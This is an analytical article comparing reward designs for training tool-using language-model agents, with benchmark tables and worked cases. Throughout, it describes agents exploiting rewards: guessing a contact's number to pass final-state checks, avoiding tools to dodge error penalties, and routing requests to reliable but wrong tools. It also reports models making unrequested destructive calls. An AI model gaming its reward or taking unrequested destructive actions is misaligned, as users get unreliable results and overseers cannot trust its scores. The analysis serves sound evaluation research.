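The third row is the most useful for designing a milestone reward. When all milestones counted equally, the agent did slightly worse than GraphGPO, which has no milestones. The full method's lead is modest. The ALFWorld test has 134 tasks, so three points are about four tasks, and the repeated tests used a single training run per method. GraphGPO's published WebShop score was 78.65%, about the same as MileGPO's.

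A pair of training runs shows how such statistics can mislead. A shopper wants a kelly green shirt in a youth fit, size x-small, for under $40. Both runs find the same shirt for $16.99. One agent picks the colour and size and buys it after five actions, which scores 0.9 but counts as a failure. The other takes 28 actions, selects "youth" along the way and succeeds. MileGPO gives more milestone credit to the successful run's first search, and Qian, Wu and colleagues present this as a correction, because the failed run had searched in the wrong price range. But both searches led to the same shirt. The failed agent's mistake seems to have come three clicks later, when it didn't choose the youth fit.

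### Can partial credit change the best strategy?

The standard warning about partial credit is a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point and collected the reward on each lap, as Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

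Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as the number of subgoals already reached, and pays the agent for changes in it:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount, the factor that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With $F$ added, riding away loses as much reward as riding back gains. Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ never changes which strategy is best, and that no other form of extra reward guarantees this in every environment. MileGPO's step credit doesn't have the form of $F$ because it ignores falls in the potential, as Qian, Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

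Tasks that end need one more condition. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the payments over a run of $N$ steps. Nearly everything cancels, because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. If $U$ is the run's original return, its return with the extra payments is

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Unlike the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$, the final potential depends on what the agent does, so it can change which strategy is best unless the designer sets it to zero wherever a run ends. In Grześ's counterexample, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the agent gets 110 for the first ending and 1,000 for the second.

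Milestone credit given at the end of a run breaks this condition. Suppose the potential is the share of milestones reached, with no discounting. Run D earns 0.25 three times and reaches a potential of 0.75. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to subtract that 0.75 when the run stops, which leaves run D with a total of 0, the same as under the binary check. A milestone score omits this subtraction, so run D finishes with 0.75.

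When GRPO gives each run one score, credit that satisfies the condition adds the same constant to every run of a task. Subtracting the group's mean removes that constant, so eight failed runs would still each get an advantage of zero. Potential-based shaping can speed up methods that update their estimates after every step, such as the Q-learning that Grześ discusses. But to get any signal from a group in which every run failed, a designer using GRPO has to reward unfinished work in a way that could change the best strategy.

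Suppose the agent has reached three of the four milestones, and the owner has two contacts called Ana. Texting the wrong one is a minefield and sets the score to zero. If the agent stops now, it scores 0.75. If it sends the text, it scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so it should try only if $p$ is above 0.75. Under a binary reward, stopping scores 0, so the agent should try even if $p$ is 0.01.

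More generally, if stopping earns $s$ and a failed attempt earns $f$, the agent should attempt the last step when

$$p > \frac{s - f}{1 - f}$$

Under StateForge's reward, stopping earns $s = 0.67$ and texting the wrong person earns $f = 0.40$, so the agent should try only if its chance of success is above about 0.44. If a failed attempt earns as much as stopping ($f = s$), the agent should always try.

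A threshold of 0.75 isn't obviously wrong. An owner who would hate to text the wrong Ana might prefer it to the reckless guessing that a binary reward encourages, though they would rather the agent asked which Ana they meant. But the threshold depends on how many milestones the designer happened to write. If the designer splits the early work into nine milestones, stopping earns 0.9 and the agent should stop unless it is more than 90% sure.

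### When half a task is worse than none

Partial credit also assumes that each completed part leaves the user better off. Suppose the agent looks Ana up, turns on the service and texts her that the reminder has moved, but never moves it. Like run D, it has reached three of four milestones and made two of three changes. But Ana now believes something false, and the owner would have been better off if the agent had done nothing.

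The hotel task in StateForge has the same structure. The agent must remove Wi-Fi from a hotel's list of amenities and then restore it. If it stops between the two steps, the hotel appears to have no Wi-Fi. Suppose the request also includes three other changes, which the agent makes correctly, and the missing amenity counts as one unexpected change. A milestone graph would have five milestones.

| What the agent does about the Wi-Fi | Milestones | StateForge's reward |
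|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 3/5 | 1 |
| Removes it and stops | 4/5 | 0.75 |
| Removes it and restores it | 1 | 1 |

Milestones give the agent credit for the removal, which is the harmful half of the task. StateForge's reward penalises the removal because it isn't part of the net change. For the same reason, the reward can't be used to determine whether the agent did the job at all.

Scoring by state difference also fails when the second half of a task creates something new. If a customer asks an agent to cancel one flight and book another, the target contains both changes. An agent that cancels and then stops scores 1/2, while one that does nothing scores 0, even though only the first leaves the customer without a flight. The designer can give credit only when both changes are complete, but then both agents score 0. To rank the first agent below the second, the designer has to give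 the half-finished state a negative score.

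## What does an agent learn when trained on each criterion?

A designer can work out on paper which runs a criterion favours, but needs a training experiment to find out what an agent learns from it. Most such experiments change the reward, the data and the method together, but in *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B several times, changing only the reward.

### One model, three rewards

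The DepthBench benchmark has 1,710 requests and 163 working tools. It groups requests by the number of calls they need, from none (no available tool fits) to six. For example, listing the cars for sale nearby takes three calls, which find the user's location, find dealerships there, and fetch their listings. The model writes the whole chain at once, with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet. None of the tools in the test appear in training.

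The first reward checks only the format and the final answer. The second is ToolRL's matching formula. The third, TIER, needs no reference sequence. It adds up four components, for a maximum of 10 points, and rescales the total to between 0 and 1:

- **Format (0 or 1):** the program can parse the output. If it can't, the whole reward is zero.
- **Schema (0 to 3):** tool names, argument names and argument types are worth a point each. Each wrong argument name or type costs a quarter of a point, and a nonexistent tool costs all three points.
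- **Execution (0 or 1):** every call runs without an error.
- **Answer (0 or 5):** the final answer is correct.

These are the percentages of correct answers by number of calls:

| Training | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 98 | 94 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ToolRL's formula | 92 | 90 | 15 | 17 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| TIER | 98 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 93 | 90 | 90 |
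| Untrained | 76 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained, three examples in the prompt | 88 | 85 | 72 | 60 | 70 | 58 | 50 |
| Implied number of test items | 51 | 480 | 95 | 75 | 45 | 10 | 10 |

The item counts in the last row follow from the percentages for ToolRL and TIER. Some of the other rows don't fit these counts exactly and may be averages. At five and six calls, TIER's 90% means nine correct answers out of ten. With so few items, the true rate could be between about 55% and nearly 100%, but the choice of items can't explain a gap as large as nine to zero. The overall scores (66%, 67% and 99%) depend mostly on the 480 single-call requests.

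### Why the answer is worth half the reward

Kulkarni and colleagues found that when the answer counted for less, the model learned to write valid calls that ran smoothly and produced wrong answers. Training then stalled. GRPO's formula makes this easy to reproduce. Suppose one run in a group of eight is correct, three contain valid calls but give a wrong answer, and four are unreadable. The advantages are:

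| Value of a correct answer | Correct run | Valid but wrong | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| 1 point | +1.28 | +0.90 | −0.99 |

A wrong run gets about 70% as much reinforcement as the correct one when the answer is worth one point, and about 27% when it is worth five. Kulkarni and colleagues chose the weights in preliminary tests and didn't study how sensitive the results are to them.

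When the reward covered format, execution and the answer but not the schema, single-call accuracy fell to 87%, below the answer-only result. According to the training logs, the model learned to send most requests to a few tools that ran reliably, whether or not they suited the request.

With the schema points restored and the execution point removed, accuracy was 15% on chains of two calls, 22% on chains of four, and 0% on chains of five and six. The agent learned long chains only with the full reward. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the components work as a set, but it is odd that a single point for execution would raise four-call accuracy from 22% to 93%, because a call that fits the schema of a deterministic tool will usually run anyway.

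Another possibility is that the ability to chain calls appears suddenly. In a TIER run with standard GRPO, the reward stayed around 0.72 to 0.75 from step 100 to step 350, then rose sharply after step 400. If other runs behave like this, a reward could appear unable to teach chaining simply because the jump didn't happen in the run that tested it. Repeating each ablation several times would help settle this.

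### Why did the other two rewards fail?

Kulkarni and colleagues argue that the answer-only reward gives too little feedback, but the untrained model got none of the chained requests right, so there was almost nothing to reinforce. After three worked examples, the same model got 72% of two-call requests right, and its overall score of 80% beat both trained baselines. It could evidently plan chains already and mainly needed examples of how to write them. Starting answer-only training with those examples in the prompt would be a fairer test.

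Answer-only training can work even when a model rarely succeeds at first. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the household tasks in ALFWorld. Before training, the model completed 0% to 4% of the longest tasks, depending on the prompt. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for finishing, raised this to 53.5%. The shorter tasks probably supplied the first successes, and an ALFWorld agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next.

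Their own method, BEACON, raised the figure to 92.9%. When a stretch of a run ends in a milestone, BEACON rewards each action in that stretch, giving more credit to actions closer to the milestone. It also compares those actions only with actions from other runs that reached the same milestone, so the gain can't be attributed to the milestone reward alone.

Kulkarni and colleagues argue that ToolRL's formula penalises valid alternatives. In one of their examples, the user asks for Japanese restaurants in San Diego rated above 4.2. The agent finds the restaurants and can then filter them by cuisine and by rating in either order. The three calls have five arguments in total, so the maximum score under ToolRL's formula is 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 points.

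If the reference filters by cuisine first, an agent that filters by rating first is also correct, but two of its arguments have different placeholders from the reference. It gets 7 of the 9 points, for a correctness reward of 1.67 out of 3. An agent that follows the reference order but wrongly asks for a rating above 4.0 gets 8 points and a higher reward of 2.33.

This flaw can't explain the whole collapse. A two-call chain seldom has a valid alternative order, yet the ToolRL model got only 15% of two-call requests right. Its accuracy rose to 24% on four-call requests, where valid alternatives should be more common.

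The baseline also did unusually badly on other tests. It scored 0.4% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, where the untrained model scored 33.4% and the ToolRL model in Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues' experiments scored 48.9%. The baseline also recognised fewer than 1% of the cases in which no tool fitted. On NestFUL, a separate benchmark of nested calls, a Qwen3-8B trained with ToolRL produced exactly the right calls 47.6% of the time, compared with 68.4% with TIER. The ToolRL result on NestFUL is hard to reconcile with the idea that its reward can't teach chains of calls.

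Kulkarni and colleagues built both DepthBench and the winning reward, and they trained well over 100 model configurations during the project. The advantage is much smaller on a benchmark they didn't build:

| Training | BFCL overall | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 33.4% |
| Answer only | 66.3% | 34.0% |
| TIER | 68.9% | 39.1% |

The lead over answer-only training shrank from 32 points to less than 3. The training data had a larger effect on the multi-turn score, which fell to 24.1% and 21.2% when the TIER model was trained on two much larger datasets. Those datasets had no working tools, so an answer counted as correct if it matched the required arguments of a recorded call.

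TIER's result also concerns requests for information, not changes to stored data. If a final-state check replaced the answer check in the dentist task, run E would get full marks for guessing Ana's number. Run C would get 0.9, because its first attempt to send the text failed, and run D would get 0.5 without sending anything.

### Strict and loose matching

In *MENTOR*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) also compared several rewards under the same training method. They trained small Qwen models on mathematical problems, with tools for operations such as subtraction and square roots. A much larger model supplied the reference runs. The strict reward was adapted from ToolRL's. The loose one gave credit if the agent used the same set of tools as the reference, in any order and any number of times.

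These are the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model, trained once with each reward. The BFCL and document-search tests used tools it hadn't seen in training.

| Reward | Mathematics | BFCL | Document search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 25.9 | 30.7 | 18.2 |
| Answer, no invalid calls | 26.7 | 30.6 | 8.6 |
| Answer, strict matching | 26.4 | 29.9 | 15.6 |
| Answer, strict matching, no invalid calls | 26.8 | 30.5 | 18.2 |
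| Answer, loose matching, no invalid calls | 28.0 | 31.5 | 21.1 |

With the answer-only reward, the model used its tools less and less as training went on. The model trained with strict matching kept using them, but it also kept making invalid calls, and on unfamiliar tasks it repeated calls more often than the answer-only model did.

With the reward in the second row, which penalises errors, the document-search score fell by more than half, possibly because an agent can avoid invalid calls by making no calls at all. Adding either kind of matching to this reward prevented the fall.

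Most of the other differences are small. In a second comparison, averaged over ten test runs, strict matching scored slightly higher than the answer-only reward on all three tests, reversing two of the results above. Choi and colleagues also tried looser rewards based on the order of the tools, the number of calls or partial overlap. All of them kept tool use high, and their mathematics scores ranged only from 27.0 to 28.0.

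None of these models collapsed the way TIER's ToolRL baseline did. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes using ToolRL's formula, applied turn by turn, to train a much larger model, in the hundred-billion-parameter range, though only as one part of its training.

### Rewarding complete information

An answer-based reward requires a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, estimate that only about 1% of real-world queries in their industrial setting have one. Their method, RLTR, rewards an agent for gathering everything it needs instead.

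A language model reads the agent's tool calls and their outputs and judges whether the information is complete. If the question is how many days remain until the next Summer Olympics, the agent must both find the opening date and run the calculation. The reward averages several such judgments and deducts points for repeated or incorrect calls. It doesn't use a reference sequence, so any sequence of calls that gets the information can earn the full reward. The trained model plans and makes the calls, and a separate model writes the answer.

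Li and colleagues tested 8-billion-parameter models on 855 factual questions in Chinese, chosen because strong models couldn't answer them without tools:

| Stage | Model that plans and answers | Model that only plans |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 41.4% | 44.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45.2%, rewarded for the answer | 51.6%, rewarded for completeness |

Separating planning from answering produced nearly half of the final lead before the reward changed. Reinforcement learning with PPO then added 7.2 points with the completeness reward and 3.8 with the answer reward. With GRPO, training with the completeness reward reached only 47.4%.

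The answer reward was also unreliable, because a language model had to judge answers without knowing the right ones. On 925 attempts labelled by people, the completeness judgment matched the human label 74.6% of the time and the answer judgment 65.3%. RLTR's results therefore support supervising the path when nobody can check the answer, but they are much weaker evidence about tasks with a known answer or target state.

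The RLTR model learned to use its tools more, but the answer-trained model didn't. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that answer-only training led a small model to avoid tools.

### Training on final states

Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, used language models to write 191 simulated environments and about 7,000 scenarios. Each task has a list of true-or-false checks on the final state, and the reward is the share of checks that pass. Unlike StateForge's reward, it has no general deduction for unexpected changes.

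These are the scores for the smallest and largest models, on benchmarks outside the training environments. ACEBench is another test of multi-step tool use.

| Model | Training | BFCL multi-turn | τ-bench | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | None | 9.8 | 12.5 | 32.0 |
| | Final-state reward | 12.1 | 13.1 | 32.2 |
| | Imitation | 18.1 | 17.4 | 43.6 |
| | Imitation, then final-state reward | 23.0 | 16.3 | 50.0 |
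| 8 billion | None | 28.9 | 38.2 | 60.0 |
| | Final-state reward | 37.6 | 42.3 | 63.1 |
| | Imitation | 37.0 | 41.4 | 71.7 |
| | Imitation, then final-state reward | 41.9 | 44.8 | 72.5 |

On BFCL and τ-bench, the larger model learned about as much from the final-state reward as from imitation. The smaller model learned little from the reward alone but gained more on BFCL and ACEBench when it was trained by imitation first. Song and colleagues suggest that small models explore less effectively. The answer-only model on DepthBench may have had the same problem.

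Unlike EnvScaler, *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares different rewards. The researchers generated 1,000 environments with databases, used 526 for training, and tried three ways of deciding whether a run had succeeded. The first was a program that inspected the changes to the database and the final answer. The second was a language model that read the run. The third was a language model that read both the run and the program's findings, and could give a reward of 0.1 for partly finished work.

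| Basis of the reward | 8 billion, BFCL | 8 billion, τ²-bench | 14 billion, BFCL | 14 billion, τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.8 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Program | 60.0 | 29.6 | 65.0 | 29.5 |
| Language model | 55.5 | 26.4 | 65.4 | 31.0 |
| Language model with the program's findings | 65.9 | 33.5 | 70.2 | 39.0 |

Training with the program alone improved both BFCL scores but lowered the larger model's τ²-bench score by seven points. Wang, Xu and colleagues blame faults in the environments, which can make a strict check reject good runs. Two language models reviewed 100 of the environments. One found bugs in 74% of them and judged 14% of the tasks impossible to complete, while the other found bugs in 83% and judged 11.5% of the tasks impossible.

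Even the best reward mostly improved simple calls. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.6% to 80.4% on one set of BFCL's single-turn requests, but only from 43.9% to 45.0% on the multi-turn part. Every malformed call ended the run with a reward of −1, so some of the gain may come from cleaner formatting. The model also invented unsuitable calls more often, and its score on BFCL's tests for this fell from 76.4% to 70.8%. The training tasks never required a refusal, and the format rule penalised refusing.

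### Do good function calls lead to good service?

In Wang, Xu and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter EnvScaler model improved from 26.4% to 39.4% on τ²-bench, which tests customer service, but fell from 59.6% to 33.7% on the same single-turn requests, which test isolated tool calls. The model had to call every tool through two general-purpose ones, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

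Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory2Gym*, found a large gap in the other direction. They compared their own 8-billion-parameter model with one from EnvFactory:

| Model | BFCL overall | BFCL multi-turn, basic tasks | τ-bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 67.3 | 36.0 | 27.9 | 25.0 |
| EnvFactory | 77.6 | 68.0 | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Trajectory2Gym | 78.6 | 68.0 | 51.1 | 74.2 |

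The two trained models score almost the same on BFCL but differ by 47.5 points on τ²-bench. More than half of that gap comes from the telecom tasks, in which the agent has to adapt to what customers report about their devices. EnvFactory's model scored 12.5% on these tasks, and Hu and colleagues' model scored 95%. On the older τ-bench, the gap is only 11 points.

A high function-calling score is weak evidence that an agent can handle tasks in which one change affects what it can do next. In one retail case, an agent changed the items in an order before it tried to correct the address. Each call was valid, but changing the items also changed the order's status, which blocked the address correction.

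The comparison is weaker evidence about rewards, because Trajectory2Gym uses imitation, not reinforcement learning, and its model had already seen the airline tasks in τ-bench during training. Hu and colleagues tested how to choose the actions the model should imitate. Using successful runs with looser rules gave an average of 65.2% across the three benchmarks, and also requiring each action to be based on information the agent could see gave 68.0%. This requirement would keep the guessed phone number in run E out of the training examples. The gain is small, though, and comes from a single training run for each version.

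### Which habits have researchers measured?

Benchmark scores show whether an agent completes more tasks, but they often don't show what it does differently. For most habits, the evidence is indirect:

| Training signal | Copying one path | Recovering from errors | Exploring alternatives | Using new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory matching | Choice of tools measured, order inferred | Invalid calls measured, recovery inferred | Inferred | Measured, with conflicting results |
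| Milestones | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Little evidence |
| Final state | Inferred | Inferred | Partly measured | Measured |
| Final answer | Choice of tools measured | Invalid calls measured, recovery inferred | Inferred | Measured |

Choi and colleagues measured how closely each agent's mix of tools resembled the reference model's. Agents trained with the answer-only reward scored 82.5, compared with 86.3 for strict matching and 88.6 for loose matching. The measure ignores order, so it can't show whether an agent trained on matching sticks to the reference order when another would also work. The restaurant request would be a good test of this because it has two valid orders.

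The evidence about imitation is clearer. In Wang, Yan and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, a model that imitated ideal runs completed 43% of the tasks, while BEACON's model completed 91.4%.

**Recovering from errors.** Before training, 31.6% of Qwen3-8B's calls in Choi and colleagues' tests were invalid. Its accuracy was 73.2% normally and 43.4% when a run contained an invalid call, though harder problems may cause both the invalid calls and the wrong answers. The large reference model's accuracy fell by only half a point when a run contained an invalid call. Rewarding runs without invalid calls brought the error rate close to zero for the 7-billion-parameter model, but an agent that always writes valid calls may still be unable to recover when a service is down.

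TIER's training can't teach recovery, because the model writes all its calls before it sees any replies. A final-state reward allows recovery, since run C passes, but the gains reported in EnvScaler and Agent World Model combine recovery with other skills. Training examples may also offer little practice at recovery. In Hu and colleagues' pool of 34,772 candidate runs, only 10% contained a well-founded action after a genuine error.

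Nearly all the reward experiments test how well agents **use new tools**. TIER's model handled unseen tools well on DepthBench but gained much less on BFCL. Training on trajectory matching led to a very low BFCL score in Kulkarni and colleagues' experiment and a normal one in Choi and colleagues'. For milestones, the nearest evidence is that ADMIRE's phone agent did better on a second set of phone tasks than an agent trained only on outcomes.

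**Exploring alternatives.** Wang, Xu and colleagues gave each agent four attempts at every τ²-bench task. Training the 8-billion-parameter model with their combined reward raised its average success rate from 26.4% to 33.5%, and the share of tasks it solved at least once from 50.7% to 55.4%. That share should have stayed about the same if training had only made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already solve. The agent can apparently solve some new tasks, but these figures don't show whether it knows more than one way to solve any of them.

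## What is gained by combining criteria?

Trajectory matching can reject a good run because it took an unusual route, while a final-state check can accept a run in which the agent reached the right state by guessing. To get the strengths of both, a designer can score each run by both criteria and combine the results.

### Sums and gates

In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, a run that matches half the reference calls but ends in the right state gets 0.75. A gate requires every check to pass, so the same run gets 0. τ-bench implements a gate by multiplying binary scores.

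Some schemes combine a gate with a sum or average. ToolSandbox averages its milestones but uses minefields as a gate, and TIER adds up its components only if the program can parse the output. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, tries to get the effect of a gate from a sum by giving safety checks the largest weights, so that many routine successes don't mask an unsafe action. This is weaker than a gate. If leaking personal information lost an agent 30% of the total weight, an agent that did everything else right would still score 70 out of 100.

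A gate, which requires a run to pass both checks, reduces false acceptances but adds false rejections. Suppose each check misjudges 10% of good runs and 10% of failed ones, and the errors are independent. The gate then accepts only 1% of failed runs, because both checks must be wrong, but rejects 19% of good ones, because one wrong check is enough.

Checks that use different evidence can disagree far more often than this. Im found that τ²-bench's own score and a language model reading the conversation agreed on only 56.2% of 2,160 runs. Requiring a run to pass both checks would fail the other 43.8%, including every good run that one of them misjudged.

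### The dentist task under a sum and a gate

The table combines a matching score with a strict comparison of the final state, weighted equally. The matching score is recall in the any-order columns, where the gate requires full recall, and exact match in the exact columns. The table also includes a variant of run A in which the agent finds Ana's number in an old message instead of the contacts.

| Run | Any order, sum | Any order, gate | Exact, sum | Exact, gate |
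|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (follows the reference) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (different order) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E (guesses the number) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Number from an old message | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D (never sends) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F (sends twice) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With any-order matching, the gate rejects run E, which a final-state check alone wrongly accepts, and run F, which any-order matching alone wrongly accepts. But it also rejects the agent that looked in an old message, though a final-state check would have passed that agent. Neither combination can distinguish this agent from the one that guessed.

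With exact matching, the gate also rejects run B. The state check then adds nothing, because any run that passes exact matching makes the same calls in the same order and so leaves the same state. The sum gives run B half credit, but it also gives run E half credit.

Under the any-order sum, run E loses only 0.1 for guessing, but GRPO rescales the scores within each group. In a group of runs A, B, C and E, run E gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as under the gate. In a group with seven runs like D, run E gets +2.65, while the gate gives every run 0. An agent that usually fails could therefore learn early in training to guess and have to unlearn it later.

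### EnvFactory's weighted sum

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, trained agents with a sum of this kind. They argue that neither a reference sequence nor a final database is enough to determine whether a run is correct. Their reward is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

where $R_{\text{traj}}$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the calls match the reference, $R_{\text{state}}$ measures whether the final databases are equivalent, and $P_{\text{length}}$ is a penalty for unnecessarily long sequences. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between matching and state, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty.

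The program produces a reference by having an agent attempt each generated task several times and keeping the run that solves it best. It then removes redundant calls and masks arguments whose values don't affect correctness, such as the number of results requested in a contact search. Masking helps with optional arguments, but not when an agent makes a different call, such as searching old messages for Ana's number.

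As with OTC-PO, the length penalty can favour guessing. Run E makes one fewer call than run A, so it scores higher under the any-order sum if the penalty per call exceeds 0.1.

#### How strong is the ablation?

Xu and colleagues trained models with five values of $\alpha$ (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1) and tested them on BFCL. Equal weighting did best, with a peak accuracy of 41.38%. Matching alone and final state alone did worse, and Xu and colleagues conclude that effective training needs both.

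That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The score of 41.38% is 331 of the 800 multi-turn tasks, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, treating the tasks as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the tasks are variations on 200 conversations. Reporting peak accuracy also favours whichever training run happened to score highest by chance at some point.

The ablation probably used the 4-billion-parameter model, which reached the same score when trained without imitation. That model scored 33.50% before training, so reinforcement learning added 7.9 points. Scores for different weights can therefore differ by at most 7.9 points, unless a bad weight made the model worse than it was before training. Repeated training runs and a second benchmark would show whether the ranking of the weights is real.

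Another comparison in the same work suggests that a final-state reward can do just as well. EnvScaler's models, which learned from imitation and then from a final-state reward, had these scores on BFCL's multi-turn part:

| Model size | EnvScaler (final state) | EnvFactory (mixed reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 30.13 | 28.38 |
| 4 billion | 45.00 | 48.50 |
| 8 billion | 51.88 | 49.00 |

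EnvScaler did better at two of the three sizes. It also had about four and a half times as many training tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward. But any advantage of the mixed reward seems small enough for more data to cancel it out.

### RC-GRPO's gate

Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, multiply two binary checks:

$$R = R_{\text{state}} \cdot R_{\text{action}}$$

The first score is 1 if the final state equals the state the reference calls produce. The second score is 1 if every required call appears in the run with the right arguments, in any order. The agent may add optional arguments and extra calls.

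In their example, the agent has to move `report.csv` to an archive and delete `temp.log`. If it deletes the log before moving the report, it scores 1. If it does both and then creates a new `temp.log`, it has made every required call but left the wrong state, so it scores 0. The gate would also give 0 to an agent that copied the report to the archive and deleted the original, because the run has no "move" call, even though the files end up in the right place.

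A binary gate makes it more likely that all the runs in a group get the same score, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group. To make this less likely, Zhong and colleagues first fine-tune the model on 1,440 example runs, half of them failures, with a marker in each prompt that indicates whether the run succeeded. During GRPO, each of the five runs in a group gets a success or failure marker at random, so the group is likely to contain both good and bad attempts. In testing, the model always gets the success marker.

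These are the percentages of 80 BFCL multi-turn tasks that each version solved:

| Training | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.25 | 0 |
| Imitation of successes, then GRPO | 48.75 | 35.00 |
| Imitation of successes, then GRPO with markers | 46.25 | 35.00 |
| Imitation with markers, then GRPO | 73.75 | 46.25 |
| Markers in both stages | 85.00 | 48.75 |

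All the trained versions used the same reward, so the results show the effect of the markers and the failed examples but not whether the gate helps. Testing that would require training the same model with each check alone.

The best Qwen model also beat Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 61.25% and has since been superseded. But the Qwen model had trained on the other 720 tasks from the same benchmark. Zhong and colleagues write that they kept all versions of a conversation on the same side of the split, but then each of BFCL's four categories would have the same number of test tasks, and they have 18, 23, 17 and 22. Some conversations must therefore have slightly different versions in both the training and test sets, so the model may have practised their solutions.

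### What BFCL's multi-turn tests check

The multi-turn part of BFCL is itself a gate. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the checker's code and found that it runs two comparisons after each of the user's turns:

- **State:** the public data of every simulated service must equal the data that the reference calls produce.
- **Responses:** every result that the reference calls returned in that turn must appear among the results the agent has received so far, in any order.

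The code for the second check compares results, so a different call that returns the same result also counts. Some descriptions of the benchmark, including EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, instead present this check as a search for a minimum sequence of calls. Run B would pass both checks. Run E would fail the second because the agent never received the result of the contact search.

An agent can make extra calls and still pass a turn, as long as they leave the public data in the correct state. The code contains a check on the order of calls, but it is switched off. The conversation passes only if every turn passes, so, as *Switchcraft* (2026) notes, an agent gets no credit for fixing a mistake in a later turn.

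Kovalenko and Redchych added more conditions to this gate, such as a ban on destructive calls that aren't in the reference. Destructive calls include deleting files, sending messages and spending money. The ranking of 11 open models hardly changed, but the leader lost 14.5 points to destructive calls that nobody had requested.

#### The turn that neither check covers

Half of BFCL's multi-turn tasks withhold a tool or a detail on one turn, and the agent is supposed to ask for it. The reference for that turn is empty, and *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the checker skips the turn. The agent is therefore not penalized for guessing on that turn. But if it asks and then asks again on a later turn, when the reference contains a call, it fails the whole task, because the user is a script that never answers questions.

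Liu and Han paired 223 of these turns with versions in which nothing was missing. They scored each model by averaging how often it attempted a data-changing call when it had what it needed and how often it held back when it didn't. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the seven models, at 80.7%, but it ranked sixth on the same tasks by BFCL's official score.

Adding one line to GPT-5.4's prompt that told it to act without asking raised its official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, with no detectable change in how well it decided when to act. Neither of the gate's two checks covers the decision these tasks were designed to test.

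### τ²-bench lets each task choose its checks

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, define five kinds of check, and each task uses some of them:

- The final database equals the target.
- The agent told the customer the required information.
- Particular facts about the final state are true, for example that the customer's phone has service.
- Particular statements about the conversation are true, in a language model's judgment.
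- The run contains the required actions.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechGym*, write the score as a product over the set $\mathcal{B}$ of checks that the task uses:

$$R = \prod_{c \in \mathcal{B}} r_c, \qquad r_c \in \{0, 1\}$$

This lets the designer leave out a check that doesn't suit a task. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, such as the phone's settings, and there may be several ways to restore service, so Barres and colleagues check only facts about the final state.

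*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) documents how the choice of checks has changed between releases. In the October 2025 release, 20 of the 114 telecom tasks also require particular actions, despite the original description. That release checks retail tasks against the database and the required information. In 112 of the 114 retail tasks, the March 2026 release replaces the information check with one in which a language model judges statements, but only 40 of those tasks contain any. The database check alone now decides the other 74 retail tasks. The newer release also edits some tasks, so scores from the two releases aren't comparable.

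### What companies report and recommend

The technical report *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), on a model from the Korean company NAVER, records each τ²-bench run as a success or a failure. A reader can't tell from a recorded failure whether the agent left the wrong data or said the wrong thing.

Guidance for developers relies more on the trajectory. Google, for example, recommends matching tool calls for regression tests. Microsoft's ThinkingBox can combine a database comparison with a question about the agent's reply.

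Fan and colleagues trained an agent that talks to customers by voice, using τ²-bench's pass-or-fail score as the final reward. They also added 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracted 0.1 for each failed one. These points raised the share of groups containing runs with different rewards from 16%, with the final score alone, to 99.6%.

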